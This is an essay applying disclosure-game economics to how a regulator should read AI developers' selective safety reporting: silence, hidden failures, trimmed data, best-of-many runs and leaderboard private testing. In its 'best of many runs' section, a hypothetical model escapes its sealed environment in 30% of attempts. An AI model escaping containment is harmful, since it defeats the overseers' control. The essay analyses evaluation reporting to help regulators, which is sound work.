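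This is because only developers with results below *a* have anything to hide, and just 17% of these are candid. The regulator needs to know the candid share among developers with bad results. It could easily overestimate this share if it judged the industry by how thoroughly developers document their successes, because strategic developers publish those too.

### Large and small developers

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski observe that Dye assumes everyone knows *q* but does not explain how they learned it. For AI developers, *q* probably depends on size. A large company with its own evaluation team will have run most standard tests, while a small one may have run only a few.

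Suppose half of developers are large, with a *q* of 0.95, half are small, with a *q* of 0.55, and half of each group is candid. The regulator should then read silence as 0.24 from a large developer and 0.44 from a small one. The probability that a silent developer is concealing a result is 69% if it is large and 21% if it is small.

A regulator that ignored size and used the average *q* of 0.75 would read every silence as 0.39. Large developers would take advantage of this, and their silent models would average 0.26, while small developers' would average 0.44. The uniform reading moves credit from small developers without results to large ones that are hiding theirs, even though it may look even-handed.

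The tested share can also depend on how long a developer has had to run the test. In Shin's 2003 model of stock prices, which Ben-Porath and colleagues summarize, a manager has a new chance each period to obtain evidence about each of the firm's projects. The longer a project goes unmentioned, the more likely the manager has learnt that it failed. If all managers had to disclose what they learnt, silence would leave the price unchanged. By this reasoning, a missing escape test is weaker evidence of a bad result in a report published the week after training ends than in one published a year later.

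Raising *q* increases concealment at first and then reduces it. With half of developers candid, the proportion of all developers hiding a result is 11% when *q* is 0.5, 14.5% when it is 0.75, 13.5% when it is 0.9 and 6% when it is 0.99. Concealment rises at first because more testing gives more developers something to hide. But each of them also hides less, because the reading of silence falls from 0.45 to 0.12 over the same range, and this eventually outweighs the first effect. These figures assume that *q* is a matter of luck, whereas a real developer may avoid a test it expects to fail.

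A second source of evidence does not put the same pressure on developers. Kartik and colleagues show that if disclosing and concealing are both free, a sender hides the same results whether or not another informed party also reports, provided that the two parties' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, an outside evaluator would give the regulator more evidence about a model but would not make the developer more forthcoming.

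### When the regulator does not know the candid share

A regulator can interpret a single report without knowing the share of candid developers, *c*, exactly. If it thinks *c* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, it should read silence as 0.39, just as if it knew *c* was 0.5. Only the regulator's average estimate of *c* matters, because the expected number of concealers is proportional to 1 − *c*.

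Being wrong about that average does more harm. Suppose the regulator believes that 80% of developers are candid when in fact none are, and *q* is again 0.75. It reads silence as 0.44, so developers hide every result below that, and the silent models actually average 0.34. A third of all developers conceal a result, compared with a quarter if the regulator had known the truth. If the regulator instead treats an industry that is 80% candid as entirely strategic, it reads silence as 0.33 when the silent models average 0.44. The two errors are of similar size, but trusting developers too much also leads more of them to conceal results. Trusting them too little mostly hurts developers that have no results.

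With enough reports, the regulator could discover such a mistake. The overly trusting regulator expects 32% of developers to be silent and finds that 58% are. But it can recognize the mistake only if it knows *q*. About 40% of developers will be silent whether three quarters have results and half are candid, or 60% have results and all are candid. The correct reading of silence is 0.39 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

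The published results would help to distinguish the two cases. Out of 100 developers, about 15 would publish a result below 0.39 in the first case and about 23 in the second. A regulator that knew how safety levels are distributed could detect this difference across hundreds of developers, but not across a dozen. It might learn more from one developer's conduct over time. Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers Reputations* describes a model by Beyer and Dye in which investors come to think a manager is more forthcoming after an unfavorable forecast.

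Researchers have made such estimates for company earnings, where there is far more data. *How often do managers withhold information?* (Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, 2020) fits a model of voluntary disclosure to managers' annual earnings forecasts. It estimates that managers face an obstacle to disclosure 35% of the time, that managers who have information withhold it 17% of the time, and that silent managers have information 24% of the time.

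If all developers were strategic and 35% had no result, the formula for *a* would predict that 37% of those with results would hide them and that 41% of silent developers would be hiding one. Both figures are well above the estimates for managers. A candid share of about 60% would bring both into line with the estimates, which suggests but does not establish that many managers are candid.

However, earnings don't follow the even distribution assumed for *v*, and the fitted model covers many years, over which a manager's access to information tends to persist. The study also finds that managers' concern for the share price reduces strategic withholding by a third, because it makes investors more skeptical of silence. Managers could therefore withhold less than the simple model predicts without being any more candid.

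## Does admitting bad results show that a developer is candid?

So far each developer has had at most one result to publish or hide. A real system card covers dozens of tests, and most cards include some unflattering results. If regulators give developers credit for this, a strategic developer can anticipate it and choose which failures to admit. In the main economic models of this choice, a few admitted failures are very weak evidence of candor, and can even be evidence against it.

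### Showing every pass and no failure

*Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) gives the simplest model of a report with many results, and *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) restates it. A firm has a known number of projects, and investors can't tell whether its manager is hiding a project's failure or doesn't know the outcome yet.

Suppose there is a standard list of 20 tests for AI models. A model passes each test with probability 0.8, and the developer has run each one with probability 0.75. A typical developer then has 12 passes, 3 failures and 5 tests it never ran. If the regulator trusted every report to be complete, it would assume the missing tests were never run and expect the model to pass 80% of them. It would expect 16 passes on the whole list after a full report (12 + 5 × 0.8), but 18.4 if the developer left out its 3 failures (12 + 8 × 0.8). Strategic developers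 would gain by leaving out failures, so full reporting by them can't be an equilibrium.

Shin concentrates on an equilibrium at the opposite extreme, in which the manager shows every success and no failure. He calls this the "sanitization strategy". A regulator that expects it can still interpret the report. If *r* is the chance of passing a test and *q* is the tested share, now applied to each test separately, the chance that a missing test would be a pass is

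*r*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *rq*)

In the example this is 0.2/0.4, or one half. Of the 8 missing tests, 3 are hidden failures and 5 were never run, and the model would pass about 4 of those 5. The regulator again expects 16 passes in total, which is right on average.

Shin describes the strategy as a caricature and notes that his model has other, more complicated equilibria. The strategy also depends on there being no candid developers. If there were a few, a single admitted failure would prove that a developer was candid, since only candid developers would report failures. The regulator would then believe that the other 7 missing tests had never been run and would expect 17.6 passes instead of 16. A strategic developer could get the same estimate by admitting one failure and hiding two.

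### Why strategic developers admit failures

*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) analyzes what happens when readers know that some experts are honest. In the model, an expert has a set of arguments, each favoring one of two options. An honest expert reveals all of them, while a biased one reveals the subset that best promotes his preferred option. Experts can't invent arguments. They also can't prove that they have revealed them all, because the reader doesn't know how many there were.

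Here, the arguments correspond to passed and failed tests, the honest expert to a candid developer, and the biased expert to a strategic developer. An AI model's safety is the share of its tests that it passed. Unlike in Shin's model, the regulator has no standard list of tests and doesn't know how many the developer ran.

A strategic developer reports all its passes, because each one raises the regulator's estimate of its pass rate, but it may not hide every failure. Suppose that half of developers are candid, and that developers with 60 passes are equally likely to have any number of failures from 0 to 40. If the strategic ones hid every failure, nearly all the reports with 60 passes and no failures would come from them, and the regulator would estimate the true pass rate behind such a report at about 77%. A report with 60 passes and one failure could then come only from a candid developer,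 so the regulator would believe it and estimate 98%. Strategic developers would therefore rather admit one failure than hide them all.

Admitting more failures can't keep raising the regulator's estimate, though. If it did, every strategic developer would admit as many failures as it could, and only developers with almost no failures would report almost none. The regulator would then be right to estimate nearly 100% for those reports, which would leave little room for further admissions to raise the estimate.

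Dziuda shows that the estimate must therefore be the same for any number of admitted failures up to some limit. Fewer admitted failures suggest a safer model if the report is complete, but more hidden failures if it is not, and in equilibrium these two effects cancel. Beyond the limit, the regulator can tell that the developer is candid and treats the report as complete. The resulting estimate is lower than the one a strategic developer gets by staying within the limit, so no strategic developer goes beyond it.

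The journal version, *Strategic argumentation* (2011), keeps these conclusions. The biased expert presents arguments on both sides, the unfavorable ones do not influence the reader, and he succeeds only if he has enough favorable ones.

### Sixty passes and an unknown number of failures

Let *m* be the most failures that a strategic developer with 60 passes will admit. Dziuda's equation for *m* is

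60/(60 + *m*) = P(candid) × A(*m*) + P(strategic) × A(40)

Here A(*x*) is the average pass rate of developers with 60 passes and at most *x* failures. If we treat failures as a continuous quantity, it equals (60/*x*) × ln((60 + *x*)/60). The two probabilities apply to developers whose reports fall within the limit. A strategic developer's report always does, while a candid developer's does only if it really has *m* failures or fewer, which happens with probability *m*/40. If *c* is the candid share, then

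P(candid) = (*c* × *m*/40) / (*c* × *m*/40 + 1 − *c*)

In Dziuda's equation, the limit is the number of failures, *m*, at which the pass rate of a developer with exactly *m* failures (the left side) equals the average pass rate of all developers who report *m* or fewer (the right side).

When *c* is 0.5, the solution is *m* = 14.9. P(candid) is then 0.27, A(14.9) is 0.893 and A(40) is 0.766, so the right side is 0.80, the same as 60/74.9. The following figures are calculated from the equation and do not appear in Dziuda's paper.

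| Candid share, *c* | Most failures a strategic developer admits | Estimated pass rate for any report within the limit | Average estimate for a candid developer | Chance that a report within the limit is candid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 18.3 | 77% | 72% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 14.9 | 80% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 88% | 75% | 65% |

When half of developers are candid, a report with 60 passes and between 0 and 14 failures has only a 27% chance of coming from a candid developer, so the regulator should trust the developer less after reading it than before. The chance is this low because every strategic developer sends a report like this, while most candid developers have more failures to report.

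The exact number of failures admitted within the limit makes little difference to the chance that the developer is candid. Suppose that concealing results leaves a developer very slightly worse off, as in one version of Dziuda's model. Strategic developers with few enough failures then report them all. Among the rest, the more failures they have, the fewer they admit. When *c* is 0.5, about half the reports that admit no failures come from developers that really have none, and the rest come from strategic developers with about 40. The pass rates of these two groups are 100% and 60%, which average 80%. Reports that admit 10 failures come either from developers with exactly 10 or, slightly less often, from strategic developers with about 22. Their pass rates are 86% and 73%, which again average 80%. The chance that the developer is candid is 25% if it admits no failures and 28% if it admits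 10.

Only a report with more failures than the limit shows that a developer is candid. When *c* is 0.5, about 63% of candid developers with 60 passes send such a report, and the regulator then knows their exact pass rate. But hiding some failures would have given them a higher estimate. A candid developer with 25 failures receives an estimate of 71%, while a strategic developer with 40 failures receives 80%.

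When more developers are candid, strategic developers admit less, because the regulator is more willing to believe a good report. Dziuda proves this in general. As with a single result, strategic developers also gain when candid ones become more common. In the table, their average advantage grows from 5 to 12 percentage points as the share of candid developers rises from almost 0 to 0.9. The regulator still makes better decisions overall, because it meets fewer strategic developers.

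### Safe models that the regulator rejects

If admissions don't affect the estimate, a developer with a safe model and few tests can do little to show that the model is safe. Suppose half of developers are candid and the regulator allows only models with an estimated pass rate of at least 85%. A developer with 60 passes and 5 failures has a true pass rate of 92%. Even though it reports every result, the regulator estimates 80% and blocks the model. Dziuda calls this a *skeptic mistake* and points out that everyone in the game, including the reader, would have preferred the other decision.

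Such a developer could gain approval only with more passes. Suppose that almost no developers are candid and that nobody runs more than 100 tests. If every possible number of failures is equally likely for a given number of passes, a developer needs about 73 passes to reach an estimate of 85%. One that ran only 30 tests and passed them all would get an estimate of 52%, because the regulator can't rule out that it ran another 70.

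The regulator also makes the opposite mistake, which Dziuda calls successful persuasion. If it lowered its bar to 75%, it would allow the strategic developer with 60 passes and 40 failures but still block the candid one with 25 failures.

A regulator can reduce both kinds of error if it knows more precisely how many tests developers run. Suppose it knows that a developer with 60 passes ran 75 to 85 tests, and so had 15 to 25 failures. If almost no developers are candid, the regulator estimates a pass rate of 75%, and the true rate is between 71% and 80%. The most a strategic developer can gain by hiding failures falls from 17 percentage points to less than 5. Dziuda proves that the reader does better as the number of arguments becomes more predictable, and learns everything as that number approaches full predictability. This is one argument for having developers register their tests in advance.

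It also means a regulator might learn more from an evaluator that knows less. In an extension of the model, experts differ in how many of the relevant arguments they find. When the expert is likely to be biased, the reader can be better off with one who finds fewer arguments, provided they are nearly as representative, because the reader can more easily tell how much that expert could be hiding. Dziuda gives the example of a newspaper with few reporters, which has less material to select from. Similarly, a report from an AI developer that ran a short, predictable set of tests might be easier to interpret than one from a developer with thousands of results.

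These conclusions assume that the regulator knows which results the developer would like to hide. With tests of dangerous capabilities, the regulator may not know, since a high score on a hacking test could worry a regulator but impress customers. Dziuda finds that when an expert may be biased in either direction, the reader ignores short reports. Longer reports are still informative, because an expert who gives many arguments for one side reveals which way he might be biased.

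### Records that start at a convenient date

A developer that tests a safeguard every week and publishes the results in order can't remove a failure without leaving an obvious gap, but it might still choose when the published record begins. Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, studies this kind of omission using new hedge funds, which trade with internal money before they seek outside investors. The investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can drop the earliest returns.

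Jiang finds that managers sometimes include early bad returns in the record, even though they could start it where it looks best. These returns don't affect investors' estimates. The model has no honest managers, so managers can't be including bad returns to look honest.

Applying Jiang's formula to a safeguard shows why this happens. Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to be sound or unsound, each weekly result is correct two times out of three, and the average record is nine weeks long. A developer's results, from oldest to newest, are fail, pass, pass. Taken at face value, the two passes alone would imply an 80% chance that the safeguard is sound, and all three results would imply 67%. But the regulator suspects the developer may have left out earlier failures. In equilibrium, it estimates a 59% chance whether it sees only the two passes or all three results, and this developer shows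 all three.

If every developer cut its record to the best-looking stretch, so many of the shortest good records would come from developers hiding bad results that the regulator would estimate less than 67% for them. A developer with fail, pass, pass would then do better to show all three results and have the regulator take them at face value. Jiang assumes that the regulator would take any unexpected report at face value, and that developers report fully whenever doing so doesn't hurt them. Strategic developers therefore report records of different lengths, some of which include an early failure.

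Longer testing makes the regulator more suspicious of a given report. If the average record in this example were one and a half weeks instead of nine, the regulator's estimate after seeing the two passes would be 74%. A developer known for testing heavily would have to show more good results to get the same estimate.

### Trimming a large dataset

A strategic developer with thousands of results can make its data look like those of a better model. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) considers senders with so much data that chance variation hardly matters. A sender can drop any observations, but the receiver sees how many remain.

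Suppose that safe models fail 10% of test runs and unsafe ones fail 30%. A developer tests an unsafe model 1,000 times and gets 700 passes and 300 failures. If it publishes all the passes and only 78 of the failures, the published dataset has a 10% failure rate, the same as a safe model's. The developer has to admit some failures, because a dataset with none would not look like it came from a safe model.

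If no developer has more than 1,000 runs, a developer with a safe model and 1,000 runs can still prove that its model is safe, because it has 900 passes and an unsafe model can have at most 700. But a developer with a safe model and only 200 runs has 180 passes, and its complete data look the same as a trimmed dataset from an unsafe model with about 257 runs. If half of models are safe and every number of runs up to 1,000 is equally common, the regulator gives any dataset with fewer than 700 passes a 44% chance of coming from a safe model. The regulator's estimate for the developer with 200 runs therefore falls from 50% to 44%, even though that developer reported everything.

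Gao finds that this pattern holds in general. Senders with a lot of unfavorable data do better than they would if the receiver knew everything, while those with favorable but limited data do worse. The effect comes from the receiver's uncertainty about how much data each sender has, and it disappears as that uncertainty does. When tests have more than two possible outcomes, the sender may also have to limit how many results of one kind it shows, so that the proportions still match those of a better model.

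Gao says that admissions in Dziuda's model disappear when honest senders become extremely rare. In Dziuda's 2006 paper, however, the limit on admissions settles at a positive number, 18.3 in the example with 60 passes. If there are no candid developers at all, a report with no failures works just as well as one that admits some. The regulator estimates a 77% pass rate in either case, so the disagreement affects what reports look like but not what the regulator should conclude from them.

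### The best of many runs

A developer can also select results by repeating a test. Suppose that Cedar's model escapes from its sealed environment in 30% of attempts, and that Cedar runs a 100-attempt test ten times and publishes only the run with the fewest escapes. The number of escapes varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.6. If the variation is roughly normal, the lowest of ten counts will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so Cedar can expect to report about 23 escapes. Alder, whose model escapes at the same rate, runs the test once and can expect to report 30.

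Cedar looks candid because it reports so many escapes, all of them real. But the advantage of publishing only the best batch grows slowly with the number of batches run, from 0.6 standard deviations with two to 1.5 with ten and 2.2 with fifty. A regulator that knew Cedar had run ten batches could correct its figure by adding about 7 escapes. If the regulator knew only that half of developers publish their first batch and the other half publish the best of ten, it would have to add about 3.5 to every developer's figure, which is too much for Alder and too little for Cedar.

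Selection is harder to judge when a developer tests several versions of a model and releases the one that scores best, because that version's lead may be partly luck and partly real. Suppose that ten versions differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that luck adds variation of the same size to their scores. On average, the winner will score about 22 points above the mean, and half of that lead will be real. The published score will then overstate the winner's quality by about 11 points, even though the developer was right to release it.

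The best-documented case in AI concerns general performance rather than safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could privately test unreleased versions there and see the scores before deciding what to release. The researchers counted 27 private Meta models before Meta released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

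Singh and colleagues couldn't see how these private versions scored, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Choosing the better score would have moved either model up the rankings, although the difference between the identical copies was due only to chance.

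LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores don't really differ because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company that publishes the better of two scores still benefits from random differences, so the concern about selection remains. LMArena also denies giving large companies special treatment and says that any provider could test as many versions as its capacity allowed.

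The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports the result as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operators reply in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions and that its result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena's own analysis puts the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

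Singh and colleagues report margins of about 20 points either way for the identical copies. If these are 95% intervals, the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points above its true level. That is much closer to LMArena's figure than to a gain of 100 points, which suggests that most of any very large gain would have to come from real differences between versions. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, since many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on people trusting its rankings.

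LMArena first replied that companies could not report just their highest score, because it published only the score of the model they released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that companies could still look at the scores before choosing which model to release. LMArena's stronger argument is that people keep voting after the release. Those new votes played no part in the choice, so luck inflates the score less as they accumulate. Under a policy in place by September 2025, the score of a model that LMArena tested before release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive (LMArena, 2025). LMArena still shares the results of private tests only with the company concerned.

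A safety test in a system card usually has no such stream of new results. If Cedar reports 23 escapes from its best batch, the figure will stay at 23 unless someone reruns the test on the released model.

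## How skeptical should the regulator be, and should it commit in advance?

The regulator should mark a developer down more if the developer probably had more results to choose from, whether it stays silent, lists only its passes or publishes its best batch. Rappoport proves a general version of this for reports of any complexity. The theorem also shows exactly which beliefs about a developer should make a regulator more skeptical.

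### Who can pass for whom

Rappoport starts with a *disclosure order*, which ranks developers by whether one can look like another by leaving out test results. A developer that passed a hacking test and failed a pathogen test can look like one that has only the hacking result, or one that has no results. It can't look like a developer that passed the pathogen test. Two developers can't be ranked against each other if one has only a hacking result and the other has only a pathogen result, because neither can look like the other.

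Now take two regulators with different beliefs. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability the first gives to a developer holding the set of results *t*, and *g*(*t*) the probability the second gives to it. The first regulator *expects more evidence* than the second if

*f*(*t*)/*f*(*t*′) ≥ *g*(*t*)/*g*(*t*′)

whenever a developer with *t* can pass for one with *t*′. In other words, the first regulator thinks it relatively more likely that any given report is an edited version of something longer.

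Under the theorem, when two regulators have the same goals, a developer never gets a better estimate from the one that expects more evidence, whatever results the developer has and whatever it reports. This holds for any shared goals. For example, both regulators might worry more about overestimates than underestimates, or care far more about hacking than pathogens. The converse also holds when both regulators consider the same sets of results possible. If developers never get a better estimate from the first regulator than from the second, whatever goals the two share, the first must expect more evidence in this sense.

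Suppose a large laboratory and a small one each file a report that lists 10 passes and nothing else. As before, there are 20 standard tests, a model passes each with probability 0.8, and strategic developers show every pass and no failure. The large laboratory has run each test with probability 0.95, so a test missing from its report would be a pass only one time in six, and the regulator expects its model to pass 11.7 of the 20 tests. The small laboratory has run each test with probability 0.6, so a missing test would be a pass 62% of the time, and the regulator expects 16.2 passes.

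Rappoport gives the example of a prosecutor choosing jurors. Research on the "CSI effect" found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence, so a prosecutor would prefer jurors who expect little forensic evidence. A firm known for keeping detailed records has a similar problem when it shows only a few of them.

A regulator with correct beliefs doesn't penalize laboratories for testing more. On average, the large laboratory shows 15.2 passes and the small one 9.6, and the regulator corrects both to 16, the right figure. A laboratory gains or loses on average only when the regulator is mistaken about its size. A small laboratory taken for a large one would average 11.3, and a large one taken for small would average 18.2. A strategic laboratory would therefore want to look as if it tests less than it does.

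### Why the average number of tests is not enough

A developer that runs more tests on average doesn't always deserve more skepticism. Suppose two developers, Elm and Fir, can each run up to two tests in a fixed order, and models pass each test half the time. Elm runs neither test 10% of the time, only the first 50% of the time, and both 40% of the time. For Fir, the figures are 40%, 20% and 40%. Elm runs 1.3 tests on average and Fir runs 1.

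Elm and Fir both report that they passed the first test, and neither mentions the second. The regulator should give Elm a 36% chance of passing the second test and Fir only 25%. Fir tests less overall, but it usually runs the second test once it has run the first, so its missing result is more suspicious. Rappoport's definition handles this correctly because it compares each pair of possible records instead of comparing averages. It can't rank a laboratory known for testing hacking ability against one known for testing biology. The regulator should be more suspicious of each laboratory when the missing result is from the kind of test it is known for running.

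When only one result is possible, a regulator that expects more evidence attributes more of the silence to hidden bad results. With several results, the hidden ones are not always bad. In another of Rappoport's examples, a juror rates a prosecutor's case at 0.5 with no witnesses and at 0.6 if one witness saw the defendant commit the crime at 8 a.m. If a second witness saw him commit it at 11, the juror rates the case at 0 because the two contradict each other.

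Suppose these three situations are equally likely. A prosecutor with only the first witness does better to present nobody. The juror rates silence at 0.37, but would respond to one witness by suspecting that there was a second and rating the case at 0.3. If the juror came to expect more evidence, some probability would move from no witness to one, which by itself would raise the value of silence, and some would move from one witness to two, which would lower it. Rappoport proves that the two shifts together can never raise the value of silence.

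### Where candid developers fit

A candid developer reports all its results, so it can't pass for a developer with fewer. A strategic developer with the same results can withhold some to pass for any developer with fewer, or report them all to pass for the candid one.

This lets us check the candid share against Rappoport's definition. The ratio of strategic developers holding one set of results to the candid developers they can pass for is proportional to (1 − *c*)/*c*, which falls as the candid share *c* rises. The ratio between any two kinds of strategic developer stays the same as *c* changes. A regulator that believes the candid share is higher therefore expects there to be less evidence that anyone could conceal, and should be less skeptical of every report. The earlier table of candid shares is a special case with one test result.

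That table assumed that candor is independent of the results. The general argument needs a slightly weaker assumption. Candid developers may have better results than strategic ones, as long as the mix of results within each group stays the same when the candid share changes. That assumption can easily fail if the developers that become candid are the ones with good results.

In the running example with *q* at 0.75, suppose that the candid developers are exactly those with a safety level below 0.5. The candid share is 50%, nobody conceals anything, and the regulator should read silence as 0.5. If the candid developers are instead exactly those above 0.4, the candid share rises to 60%, but the regulator should read silence as 0.33, the same as if no developer were candid.

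Rappoport also shows that the penalty on candor applies even when there is more than one result. A candid developer gets the estimate its evidence warrants or the estimate a strategic developer with the same evidence would get, whichever is lower.

### A few honest developers can determine the equilibrium

The theorem applies to the equilibrium that is best for the regulator, and there may be others. Rappoport shows why this matters with an example. Suppose a developer has no evidence, only a good first result, or a good first result followed by a disastrous second one. These cases are worth 0, 10 and −5 to the regulator, and the last two are equally common. In the best equilibrium, every developer with a good first result shows it and gets an estimate of 2.5, while a developer who stays silent gets 0.

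In another equilibrium, no developer shows any evidence, because the regulator would assume that a developer showing a good first result was hiding a disastrous second one. The regulator then values silence at 2.5 times the share of developers it expects to have evidence, which is 1 if it expects 40% and 2 if it expects 80%. Expecting more evidence therefore makes the regulator less skeptical, the opposite of the theorem's result for the best equilibrium.

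*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) gives a reason to disregard equilibria like the second one. It assumes a very small chance that the sender tells the whole truth regardless of incentives, and that a sender tells the whole truth when it would gain nothing by holding back. It calls the equilibria that survive these assumptions *truth-leaning*. The 2015 version notes that the small chance could represent senders who are not strategic, which here means a tiny share of candid developers.

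Even a few candid developers are enough to prevent every developer from staying silent, though they are too rare to affect the averages. Some of the candid developers with one good result will show it. If nobody else does, the regulator has to read that report as 10 instead of −5. Strategic developers then want to send the same report, including those with a disastrous second result, and the estimate settles at 2.5.

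Hart and colleagues prove that truth-leaning equilibria are the best ones for the receiver. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) adds a second argument for expecting the same outcome: every truth-leaning equilibrium of an evidence game survives when groups of senders can change their reports together. Except in special cases, these two ways of selecting an equilibrium lead to the same payoffs.

### Would a harsher rule produce better information?

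So far the regulator has decided what to infer after seeing each report. It could instead *commit*, which means announcing a rule beforehand and following it even when it would later prefer not to. For example, a threat to treat every silent developer as maximally unsafe would make strategic developers publish all their results. But the regulator would then have to carry out the threat even against developers that are silent because they never ran the test.

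Suppose the regulator announces that it will read silence as *s*. Strategic developers hide every result below *s*. As before, *k* is the share of developers that are both tested and strategic, so the regulator's expected loss is

loss = (1 − *q*)[1/12 + (½ − *s*)²] + *k*·*s*³/3

The first part comes from untested developers and the second from concealers. The following results are for *q* = 0.75 and no candid developers.

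| Announced reading of silence, *s* | Share of all developers concealing | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 0.045 |
| 0.33 | 25% | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 0.052 |

The harshest rule eliminates concealment, yet the regulator does no better than if it had received no reports at all. Its errors about untested developers cancel out everything it learns from the others. To find the best rule, set the slope of the loss to zero:

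(1 − *q*)(½ − *s*) = *k*·*s*²/2

The same equation determined *a*, the regulator's reading of silence without commitment. The best rule to announce is therefore the inference the regulator would have made anyway, whatever the share of candid developers. A small change in *s* affects the disclosure decisions only of developers whose results are very close to *s*. The regulator would estimate their safety at about *s* whether they published or not, so their decisions hardly affect its loss.

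Hart and colleagues prove that, in evidence games in general, the receiver gets the same outcome with or without commitment. They assume that the sender always wants a higher reward, that the receiver has a single best reward and likes others less the further they are from it, and that senders lean toward the truth.

Leniency doesn't help either. In one of their examples, a dean sets a professor's salary and wants it to match the professor's value. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence, such as a rejected paper, that they are worth 30. If the dean doesn't commit to a salary policy in advance, those worth 30 hide their evidence, and the dean pays 50 to everyone who shows none.

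To get professors to admit bad news, the dean would have to promise them at least as much pay as those who say nothing, even though they are worth less. The best he can do is pay both groups the same, which already happens without a promise. An AI regulator that offered lighter restrictions for admitting bad results would face the same problem. It would learn which models were less safe but could not restrict them more heavily than models whose developers stayed silent. It might still want the information for reasons the theoretical model leaves out, such as warning other developers.

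Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent. In the United States, courts may not hold a defendant's silence against him. They argue that a court trying to reach accurate judgments should be free to draw inferences from it. An AI regulator would do the equivalent by promising to treat every silent developer as untested (the last row of the table), which would raise the expected loss from 0.037 to 0.052. Their argument is only about accuracy, and courts have other reasons for protecting silence.

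Glazer and Rubinstein began this line of research in 2004 and 2006 by studying a listener who can only accept or reject a request. They showed that in some equilibrium the listener does as well as they would by committing in advance. Sher extended this result in 2011 to listeners with more choices. Hart and colleagues point out that these earlier models may also have equilibria that are worse for the listener, with no particular reason to expect the good one. They showed that truth-leaning selects the good equilibrium.

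Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman showed in 2019 that commitment is also unnecessary in several problems with more than one sender, such as a dean deciding which department gets a new post. According to the survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues, commitment has no value if the receiver has a best rule under which it doesn't matter how senders choose between equally good reports. This condition covers most of these results.

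### When the choice is to allow or block

Hart and colleagues assume that the regulator can adjust its response by any amount. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that truth-leaning may not select any equilibrium when the regulator can't do this.

In Jiang's example, an aviation authority can approve or reject an aircraft design. Half of the designs are bad, and the manufacturer of a bad design has evidence of the fault two times out of three. The authority gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it approves only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the design is good.

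If manufacturers hide all their bad evidence, a silent manufacturer has a good design half the time, and the authority rejects it. A manufacturer with bad evidence is then rejected whether or not it discloses the evidence, so truth-leaning requires it to disclose. But if all such manufacturers disclose, 75% of the silent ones have good designs and the authority approves them, so a manufacturer with bad evidence would gain by hiding it. Therefore, no equilibrium is truth-leaning. If the authority could choose any degree of approval between 0 and 1, with squared losses, a truth-leaning equilibrium would exist. Manufacturers would hide bad evidence and the authority would respond to silence with 0.5.

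The running example has the same gap when the bar is 0.4, *q* is 0.75 and no developer is candid. If developers below the bar hide their results, silent models average 0.34, so the regulator blocks them and the developers gain nothing by hiding. If those developers publish instead, silent models average 0.5, so the regulator allows them and hiding becomes worthwhile.

Jiang restores a prediction by making the manufacturer slightly unsure of the authority's standard. A manufacturer with bad evidence then always sees some small chance of approval if it stays silent, so it hides the evidence, and the authority almost always rejects designs whose manufacturers stay silent. This assumption seems realistic for AI, since developers rarely know a regulator's exact standard.

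The authority in Jiang's example gets zero in every equilibrium, so it loses nothing from the uncertainty about what manufacturers will do, but an AI regulator could lose a good deal. With the bar at 0.4, it is still an equilibrium for every developer to stay silent, as it was when every developer had a result, and the average gain to the public is still 0.1. In the better equilibrium, developers above the bar publish, the regulator blocks the rest, and the average gain is now 0.135.

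A few candid developers would not be enough to rule out the worse equilibrium, because strategic developers with safe models would still get approval without publishing and would have no reason to start. Announcing a standard helps most clearly in this case. Once developers expect the regulator to block any model not proven to meet the bar, that rule still sustains itself, even though some silent developers are now untested. The regulator therefore doesn't need any special power to bind itself. Commitment adds nothing to the better equilibrium, but developers learn from the announcement which equilibrium to expect.

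### When the regulator does need to bind itself

In some cases a regulator gains only if developers believe it will follow a rule it might later want to break. Whether this is so can depend on what the regulator considers a mistake. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a receiver who must guess a sender's number, from 1 to 1,000, and gains only by getting it exactly right. Senders want the guess to be high. All of them can prove their number except those at 1,000, who are twice as common as senders at any other number. The best guess after silence is 1,000, so nobody proves anything, and the receiver is right only 2 times in 1,001. If the receiver commits to guessing 0 after silence, everyone who can prove their number does, and it is right 999 times in 1,001.

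With squared errors, the same commitment would be pointless. The receiver would keep gaining by raising its response to silence until it reached the ordinary equilibrium, at about 61.8. An AI regulator might resemble the first receiver if it had to place each model in a legal category and every wrong category were equally bad. It would then be worth judging untested models less accurately to learn everything about the rest.

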